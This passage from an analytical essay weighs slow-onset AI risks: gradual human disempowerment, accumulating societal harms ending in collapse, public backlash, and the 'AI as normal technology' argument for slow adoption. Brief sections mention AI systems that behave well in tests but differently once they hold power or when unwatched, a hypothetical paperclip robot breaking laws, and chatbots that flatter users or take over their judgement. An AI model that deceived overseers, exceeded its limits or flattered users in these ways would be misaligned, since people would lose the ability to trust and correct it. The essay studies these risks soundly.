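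Lost skills are another obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy that people can no longer easily unwind because they have lost the skills to take back command. A society could rebuild these skills over a generation if it still had teachers and time, so this obstacle seems less permanent than an automated army that ignores the public.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that lost influence would be hard to recover, but they do not establish their claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible." Whether people could regain influence depends largely on who commands the automated police and armies, and on whether any major country keeps enough human control to offer an alternative.

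### Whether people would die out

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment: relative, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Rising prices for scarce resources could cause absolute disempowerment. If AI-run industries bid for land and energy and this raises the cost of necessities by 8% a year while people's incomes rise by 3%, then after twenty years people can buy only about 39% as much as before. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use.

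But a very rich economy could keep everyone alive with a small share of its output. If output were a hundred times today's, 1% of it would equal all of today's. People would die out only if those in control were unwilling to spare even a small share of land, energy and goods, or if the economy made the environment uninhabitable. The paper says only that extinction is plausible. Critch, whom it quotes, is far more pessimistic. He sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction, most of it between 2030 and 2040, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. That is one researcher's judgement, and the economic argument doesn't by itself support such a high figure.

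### Aligned AI advisers

One objection is that AI could help people keep their influence. As 80,000 Hours puts it, if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI systems will help them deal with this one. An honest AI adviser could read every proposed law, tell its user who stood to gain, and warn that wages or voting rights were giving people less influence. Millions of such advisers could also make it much easier for people to organise. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

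Better advice wouldn't remove the competitive pressure, however. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI and sees the company's share price fall because the AI had the better business strategy. The AI in this example is honest and serves the company well. The harm comes from thousands of boards following similar advice, each for good reasons.

Advisers could help most by making agreements possible. If every company would prefer a rule that kept people in certain jobs, but any company that followed it alone would lose out to competitors, their AI systems might negotiate the rule and check that everyone complied. A company that expected to outcompete the others would still have reason to refuse. It could also afford far more AI than the citizens who wanted to restrain it, unless the law gave those citizens comparable help.

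The objection is therefore convincing against a future in which nobody understands what is happening, if people choose honest advisers and listen to them. It is less convincing once people have nothing left to bargain with, so good delegates would help much more in the early years, while employers and governments still needed human cooperation.

### Control without work

Shareholders control companies without working in them, and pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies. Perhaps people could live on dividends and public payments and still run the world through their property and votes.

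Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But that power stayed in human hands, and many aristocrats remained comfortable for generations. Their wealth was also mostly in land, whereas people who held broad shares in AI companies would own part of the new economy, provided the companies continued to respect their claims.

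Ownership could be very unequal. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a world in which only a tiny fraction of people matter economically, as owners of robots. Robots also become legal persons and outnumber human voters. People lose political power in this scenario only if robots are given the vote, which human voters could refuse, at least while elections still worked.

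Pensioners are a better counterexample, but they live in societies that still need most other adults. A government that cancelled elections would have to rely on officials, soldiers and taxpayers who might refuse to cooperate. If nobody's cooperation mattered, only law and habit would protect the right to vote. Law and habit can last a long time, as Norway's experience with oil suggests. The loss of economic leverage therefore makes democracy more fragile, but it doesn't make its end inevitable.

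### Handing over control on purpose

Some people would welcome certain handovers of control to AI. 80,000 Hours mentions a future in which benevolent AI systems manage society expertly and people flourish, and another in which humanity decides to leave the world to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. Such an outcome might not be a catastrophe, even though people would have little control.

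The reply is that gradual disempowerment happens without anyone deciding on it. People could end up with a future that few would have endorsed, or could be replaced by systems with no conscious experience. A deliberate handover would at least let people debate the terms and test the arrangement while they could still withdraw from it. The objection probably does lower the share of disempowerment scenarios that count as existential catastrophes, but nobody can say by how much without deciding what makes a future good.

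### The labour market so far

The US labour share has reached a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader Commerce Department measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). That measure is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since at least 1929.

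Neither number is directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so the gaps don't show that labour's share has fallen by seven or ten points since 2025. The business measure has also been drifting down since the early 2000s, long before companies could use AI for most office work. That weakens the paper's description of the labour share as remarkably stable, and it makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the decline.

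Employment data show little sign that AI is replacing workers en masse. Since late 2019, hours worked in the business sector have grown by 0.4% a year and productivity by 2.3% a year, barely above its long-run average of 2.2%. In the third quarter, hours were unchanged while output grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but one quarter can be misleading.

Over the past year, productivity rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. If the labour share shrank in line with that gap every year, it would halve in about forty years. This estimate is rough because the bureau adjusts pay and output with different price indices. A government could still reverse such a slow decline, but the estimate would be a poor guide if AI began to replace workers faster.

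### People who let a chatbot decide

The best evidence on individual behaviour comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest, from none to severe, for three dangers: distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgement, and leading the user to hand over personal decisions.

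Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

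Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot wrote, and soon regretted it. These rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets something may never return to the conversation to say so.

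A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated showed an increase between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also appeared within high-risk topics alone, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the sample doesn't show which of these happened.

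Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. This matters for the aligned-advisers objection because companies that train chatbots to please users could reward advisers that take over users' judgement. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, however, the scores from one of the models Anthropic uses to rate answers during training did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour. The commercial pressure may therefore be weaker than users' ratings alone suggest.

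The study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and several of the researchers work for that company. Two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The AI ratings usually came within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Most importantly, people can stop letting a chatbot write their messages, but they can't choose whether the economy needs them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could link the two problems. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

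### The four questions for gradual disempowerment

Nobody knows how long the warning would be, because there is no agreement on what would count as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. A record-low labour share of income might be an early sign, but it has too many other possible causes to be a clear warning.

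Governments and voters are best placed to respond. They could tax AI revenue, require human oversight of important decisions, or limit what AI systems may own. The paper describes these measures mostly as stopgaps, because each sacrifices some economic value, which creates a reason to evade it. If only some countries adopted them, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people had the least influence.

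Gradual disempowerment reduces people's ability to respond more directly than any of the earlier scenarios, because disempowerment is the loss of that ability. People can reverse the process fairly easily while firms still employ them and soldiers are still human. Later, they would need the consent of whoever controlled the automated economy and its defences.

Slow onset can still lower this risk, mainly by giving people time to secure ownership, voting rights and control of the armed forces while their cooperation matters. An extra decade could be very valuable before they lose that leverage but would add little afterwards.

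## Accumulating harms that end in collapse

In gradual disempowerment, people could lose control without a visible disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow path, which ends in a sudden collapse. In this path, which the paper calls accumulative risk, many smaller AI harms weaken society over the years until a shock that it could once have absorbed brings it down. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, could cause an existential catastrophe.

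Researchers usually discuss the smaller harms, such as disinformation and job losses, as ethical or social problems separate from existential risk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru's, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that social harms can add up to an existential one, so people who study them separately may miss the danger.

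### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life. Propagandists use AI to tailor their messages to each person, and people who fall for one message become easier to deceive with the next. Fakes become so convincing that people can no longer trust genuine documents or even messages from friends. Criminals hijack household devices such as refrigerators and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

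Mass surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships. When citizens resist it, governments watch them more closely, and many people start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, with separate technology and financial systems.

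Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions have changed so much. Every government is busy with its own emergency, so nobody organises a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

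The main difference from Christiano's influence-seeking systems is that no AI in this scenario has to seek power. The scenario depends instead on the harms making one another worse. A country with trusted officials and healthy banks, for example, would probably recover quickly from a blackout. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how strongly the harms interact, and she calls for computer simulations to find out. The scenario therefore shows how such a collapse could happen, but gives little idea of how likely it is.

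### Hidden fragility

Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles a climate tipping point, where a system slowly loses resilience and then changes abruptly. But scientists can try to calculate an ice sheet's threshold from physics, and the ice sheet's decline doesn't damage the governments that could cut emissions. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nobody knows where the threshold is, and the harms weaken the institutions society needs to repair the damage.

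In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) offers the financial crisis as a closer comparison. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system looked sound. Suppose ten banks each keep 3 million in cash and one faces withdrawals of 5 million. It borrows 2 million from the others and nobody notices a problem. If all ten face withdrawals of 5 million on the same day, none has anything to lend.

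Accidents are an unreliable warning when harms accumulate toward collapse. People often expect a serious but survivable AI accident to persuade governments to act, as nuclear accidents did. Vredenburgh points out that a system with accumulating harms may absorb every shock until it is close to the tipping point, so such an accident may never happen.

Regulators who look at one decision at a time may miss the danger too. If each of 1,000 AI deployments adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, a regulator could reasonably approve any one of them for its benefits, but all 1,000 together carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will judge such decisions as a group, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

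### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

The reply shows that a collapse could spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic is a fairly good example of recovery, since world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021. Connections between countries also let food, engineers and spare parts reach places that need them.

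Of the three layers in the model of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Kasirzadeh addresses prevention and response but says little about resilience after a global catastrophe. Resilience greatly affects the estimate of existential risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI seriously weakens society and a 50% chance that a shock then causes a global collapse. If humanity then has a 2% chance of never recovering, the existential risk is 0.3%. If the chance of never recovering is 50%, the risk is 7.5%.

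The wars at the end of the scenario could make the collapse permanent if they involved engineered pathogens or enough nuclear weapons. A surveillance state that survived the chaos might also be very hard to remove. But the paper doesn't give the separate arguments these outcomes need. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe humanity could recover from, and her evidence supports that reading better.

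### What would count as falling resilience

Ecologists and climate scientists look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) lists this as a possible warning sign for societies, along with a rising correlation between a system's state at one moment and its state at the next.

A simple model connects the two signs. Suppose a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains after a month. The time the system takes to recover halfway is then:

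months = ln 0.5 / ln *a*

If *a* is 0.5, the system recovers halfway in one month. At 0.9 it takes about 6.6 months, and at 0.99 almost six years. In the same model, *a* is also the correlation between one month and the next, so recovery slows and the correlation rises together as the system approaches the threshold.

Measuring *a* for a society would be difficult. If its true value is 0.9, ten years of monthly data would typically narrow the estimate only to between about 0.82 and 0.98. Across that range, the time a society takes to recover halfway runs from three and a half months to almost three years, so a government could easily mistake a society near collapse for a healthy one.

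The method also has a mixed record in simpler systems. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, found that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and others slow down without shifting. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports no signal that beekeepers could have used to prevent a colony's collapse, even though researchers can measure a hive's temperature. People's reactions to trouble can also weaken the warning signs or hold a system close to its tipping point indefinitely, according to *Network resilience* (2020).

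Direct tests are more promising. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day and record which treatments stopped. A grid operator could practise restarting the network without AI. Results that worsened every year would be much better evidence of falling resilience than a general sense that society is fragile.

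Another measure is how many alternatives people have when a tool fails. In an interview for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, an expert on food and water security warned that farmers who rely too heavily on one technology become less resilient. The expert recommended using a variety of crops and techniques.

### Jedlička's critique

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticised both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment for leaving out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He argues that both accounts include positive feedback, in which one harm makes the next worse, but omit negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. They therefore depict a society that slides towards catastrophe with hardly anyone resisting.

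Negative feedback could start with how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. Such beliefs become politically important once unions, parties or protest movements organise around them.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better because many are highly skilled professionals. Hollywood writers, for instance, won contract rules on AI after their 2023 strike. He also expects a countermovement of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and income depend on AI companies, to defend the technology.

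Jedlička's account is the strongest sociological form of the onset-speed argument because it explains why people would respond, while the simple version just assumes that they will act once they see the harm. Jedlička describes how grievances turn into organised opposition, which doesn't require experts to agree or governments to show much foresight. Opposition can even begin before the harm, since people also react to the AI they expect. That would allow more time to respond, because opposition could start years before any clear warning.

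Jedlička's charge is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and she lists as an open question the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Her account also includes protest, but only as a cause of more surveillance or disorder. Jedlička is right that she gives no reason why protest should always have those effects.

### A reaction that slows AI

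Americans have become more worried about AI, and some have acted on it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of US adults are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, up from 37% in 2021. In November 2026, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas elected a governor who had called for a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

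These results contradict the view that the public is passive. But voters had several motives. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control alongside the pace of AI construction. A company that loses one site can often build elsewhere, and cheaper electricity might satisfy many opponents. Blocking a data centre also doesn't directly make power grids more secure or help people recognise fakes.

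Opposition could still allow more time for such repairs. Jedlička expects it to differ between the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, so some societies would probably adopt AI more slowly than others. The slower adopters might keep functioning during a crisis and help the rest recover, which would make a permanent collapse less likely.

### A reaction that comes too late

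In McClain and Park's figures, concern about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, even as AI has become more capable. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Politicians may react even later, and Alexander (2026), in *American opposition to AI grows*, describes them as lagging behind the public on data centres.

A simple model shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, AI harms reduce it by 6 points a year, and an ordinary shock could cause collapse once it falls below 40. Without a public reaction, resilience falls to 40 in ten years. Once the public reacts, the society restores 7% of its remaining resilience each year. The repair is proportional to what remains because it depends on working courts, reliable news and trusted officials.

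| Reaction begins | Resilience by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 94 | Back to 100 around year 9 |
| Year 3 | 82 | Below 40 around year 40 |
| Year 8 | 52 | Below 40 between years 12 and 13 |

The society can recover only if it starts reacting while its resilience is above about 86, which gives it less than two and a half years. After that, the same effort only delays the collapse. A thirty-year delay would still be valuable, since people could use it to find a stronger response, but two or three years might achieve very little. These numbers are invented, and a real society might repair itself faster as the danger became more obvious.

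### A reaction that causes upheaval

Some opposition has already turned violent. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and San Francisco police have responded to several threats against AI company employees (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Wall Street Journal). The man charged with the attack has pleaded not guilty. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) describes protesters who left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that describing AI as inevitable can make people desperate.

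Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the reaction to expected AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI. It could come before any technological breakthrough and could be peaceful. People might restrict AI so much that the breakthrough never happens. But he also describes a revolution against AI companies and the governments that support them, and a failed revolt that leaves the existing order stronger.

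An upheaval could stop a dangerous technology, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario it could also be the shock that makes society collapse. Even a failed uprising could give a government a reason to extend surveillance. Jedlička accepts that the outcome is unpredictable and warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time just because they usually have before.

Only the first kind of reaction clearly justifies an onset discount, provided that it comes early and reduces the harms themselves. A late reaction justifies one only to the extent that people can use the extra time. Upheaval could raise the risk instead. Suppose there is a 40% chance that public reaction cuts the risk to a quarter, a 40% chance that it comes too late to change anything, and a 20% chance that it causes upheaval and doubles the risk. The average effect is:

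0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9

The risk falls by only a tenth, even though a successful response is twice as likely as an upheaval. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a reaction, but how much the risk falls depends on which reaction occurs, and he doesn't offer a way to predict that.

### The four questions for accumulating harms

The weakening could last for decades, but nobody knows where the threshold is or which measurements would reveal it. There may be no warning that everyone accepts until the collapse happens, though regular stress tests could provide an earlier one.

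Many bodies could respond, including bank regulators, grid operators, election officials and courts. Kasirzadeh proposes that they monitor their own sectors and share what they find. This gives society many chances to repair individual harms, though each body may regard the combined danger as somebody else's job.

Societies become less able to respond as people lose trust in officials and in one another. This loss of ability may be smaller than in gradual disempowerment, because many workers and soldiers would still be needed and could refuse to cooperate. Once the blackouts and wars begin, governments can do little beyond handling their own emergencies.

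People can reverse most of the harms one at a time, for example by securing a grid or repealing a surveillance law. Slow onset therefore justifies a larger discount for accumulating harms than for influence-seeking AI systems, as long as people repair the damage while their institutions still work. People could perhaps also rebuild after a collapse, which lowers the existential risk further but is not part of the discount for slow onset.

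## Slow adoption as a protection

In the slow scenarios, companies and governments hand over a great deal of work to AI. The best argument for applying an onset discount to AI is that this handover will take decades, with many chances to notice problems and change course. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its effects to spread about as slowly as those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

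### From invention to use

The essay divides the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and finally organisations, habits and laws change to make good use of them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, a code editor built on them, individuals who use AI to create simple apps, and extremely personalised software.

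Faster invention does little to shorten the later stages. Suppose invention takes 2 years and the three later stages take 3, 10 and 15 years, for a total of 30. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total only falls to about 28 years.

The main historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could only learn how to make these changes by experimenting.

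Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero went from beginner to superhuman in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much each version could drive.

Another of the essay's examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The example supports caution, but it also shows that caution is uneven, since hospitals were already using the tool when this failure came to light. Researchers could find the failure because it eventually became clear which patients had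 sepsis, whereas Christiano's story is about tasks where the right answer never becomes clear.

### What slowness does for misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, so each stage of deployment gives people a chance to catch an AI that pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an organisation would try such a system on smaller tasks before trusting it with important decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

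A system might also behave well in tests and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can look for it by examining the system's internals and by using other AI, and safeguards outside the system provide further protection.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance, early in 2025, of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting risks aside because they are speculative. The asteroid comparison partly supports this objection, because astronomers had years to take measurements and an asteroid, unlike an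 AI, can't behave differently when someone is watching it.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about harms that build up, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust. They consider these extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, though they offer little argument for that judgement. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model to base them on. Their essay therefore gives reasons for an onset discount but no way to calculate its size.

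### Resilience in place of restriction

They recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and help defenders adopt AI. Many defences would work regardless of where an attack came from. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can still block the fraud.

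Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. It would also make more products depend on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

They admit that if they are wrong, some of their proposals would be dangerous. Openly released models increase competition and help defenders, but they could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is easier with some policies than others, because a government can tighten a licensing rule but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

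### The view in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argued that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) gave this condition more prominence. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he was not very worried about that possibility.

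In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI capabilities do. They now describe resilience as the most neglected defence and say it must become central.

Kapoor and Narayanan make their clearest concession about deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of slow economic change but not their optimism about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In reply, their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also write that openly available models are at most months behind the best ones, and that many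 schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience to restrictions, partly because of the history of earlier tools for finding software flaws. Those tools were far faster than any person and freely available to attackers, yet they became mainly defensive. But the early internet was less secure than this suggests, and for a while teenagers could take down major websites. Resilience also requires many more institutions to act than a ban does, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". The argument from speed of onset depends on a response to the warning, and by their account the government has mostly not responded.

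### Releasing AI in stages

AI companies make a similar argument for releasing increasingly capable systems in stages, so that society can adapt. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would let people and governments understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and write rules while the stakes were relatively low. It favoured a slow takeoff that began soon, partly because a later start might leave more unused computing power available for a sudden jump. In 2025 the company said it no longer expected AI to transform the world in a single moment, and that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

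The argument works best if each release also spreads gradually. In the 1990s, many people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home, so they had some practice. Today a company can offer a new AI capability to hundreds of millions of people at once. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* suggests that this is why adoption feels so fast, even though most people who are offered a new feature don't use it.

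A limited first release can give defenders a head start. If they get a model three months before attackers do and need two months to fix the flaws it finds, they finish a month before attackers get it. A hospital that needs two years to replace its software is still exposed for 21 months after attackers get the model. Outsiders learn little from a model that a company keeps for its own research, so staged release offers them less protection against an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

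Some developers doubt that society has enough time at the current pace. The newsletter *6/4* (2026) quotes one as writing that slowing AI development to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. It reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has said something similar.

### Who works on safety in a slow takeoff

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* that takeoff speed also affects who works on safety. In a fast takeoff, people motivated by existential risk play a larger part in alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. In a slow takeoff, as Garfinkel also expects, alignment problems show up in weaker systems, so companies study them too.

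This is a good reason for some onset discount. Many more researchers would work on the problem, and they could test their ideas on real systems. But companies have the most reason to fix the faults that lose them customers. Customers complain if a chatbot keeps giving wrong answers, but they may like it better if it flatters them. Extra years of commercial research could therefore solve many alignment problems but leave the hidden or profitable ones largely untouched.

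### How much people use AI

In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25% more done in each hour they worked with AI. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that fewer than one in ten firms were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from about one in 25 in late 2023.

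These figures show that use was shallow, but the share of firms using AI more than doubled in less than two years. If people used AI for 2% of work hours and that share doubled every year, it would reach 64% in five years. If it doubled every five years, reaching 64% would take 25 years. Only the slower path resembles electrification, and a few years of early data can't reliably show which path AI is on.

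The newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026) said in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". US productivity growth, barely above its long-run average, is consistent with that. But there are large differences between sectors within these averages. Narayanan told the July conference that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. That weakens the protection considerably, because faster AI research could speed up AI everywhere else, and slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would do little to stop it.

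### Using AI and letting it decide

A profession can use AI widely while delegating very few decisions to it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from letting AI decide.

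AI can also gain a lot of power while adoption is low. A government that used AI once a year to write its budget would hardly appear in the adoption figures, yet it might have handed over a lot of power.

A person's signature on a decision doesn't show that the person made it, either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that when a person has to approve everything an AI does, the approval usually becomes a formality or the organisation loses out to a less careful rival. The cement manager in Critch's story faces the second problem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic limits and systems that have access only to what they need. They also expect careful companies to do better in the market, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

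This is plausible when the company that uses the AI pays for the AI's mistakes. It does not help much with gradual disempowerment, where the AI may do its job well and the harm comes from people no longer being needed.

Employers could check whether their staff are still making the decisions by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation among the AI's. If staff caught 45 out of 50 wrong recommendations in the first year and only 5 out of 50 five years later, they would have handed over most of the decisions to the AI, even if someone still signed every form.

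### How a slow takeoff could raise the risk

A longer transition gives more people time to obtain dangerous systems. Suppose five organisations have such a system in the first year and the number doubles every year. If each has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk is about 1.5% over five years but 40% over ten. If better defences halved each organisation's chance every year, the ten-year risk would be 0.5%. So whether the extra years help depends largely on whether defences improve faster than access spreads.

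The AI researcher Yann LeCun sees the spread of AI as protection. In a podcast interview that *Why They Disagree* analyses, he argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. In another episode, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure, unlike a cyberattack, allows no second chance. Both could be right about different dangers. If AI spreads widely, one company is less likely to dominate the world, but a small group may be more likely to build a weapon.

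Slow adoption can also deepen dependence. Factory owners had decades to adapt to electricity, but once they had rebuilt around it, they couldn't easily go back. Dependence on electricity has been fairly safe because people still run the power stations. Dependence on AI would be more dangerous if AI also ran and checked the systems that people relied on.

The third danger is that competition lasts longer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies in many industries, including meatpacking, mining and aviation, competed by skimping on safety until regulators held them responsible for the consequences. Among self-driving car companies, Uber had notoriously lax safety and had to sell its self-driving unit, while Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because regulators revoked its licence. These cases are good evidence that safety and commercial success can go together.

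Regulators could act in these cases because crashes and injuries are easy to trace. The essay contrasts these cases with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and regulators have been slow to act. Most harms in the slow AI scenarios are more like those of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument offers little reassurance about rival states that automate their armed forces.

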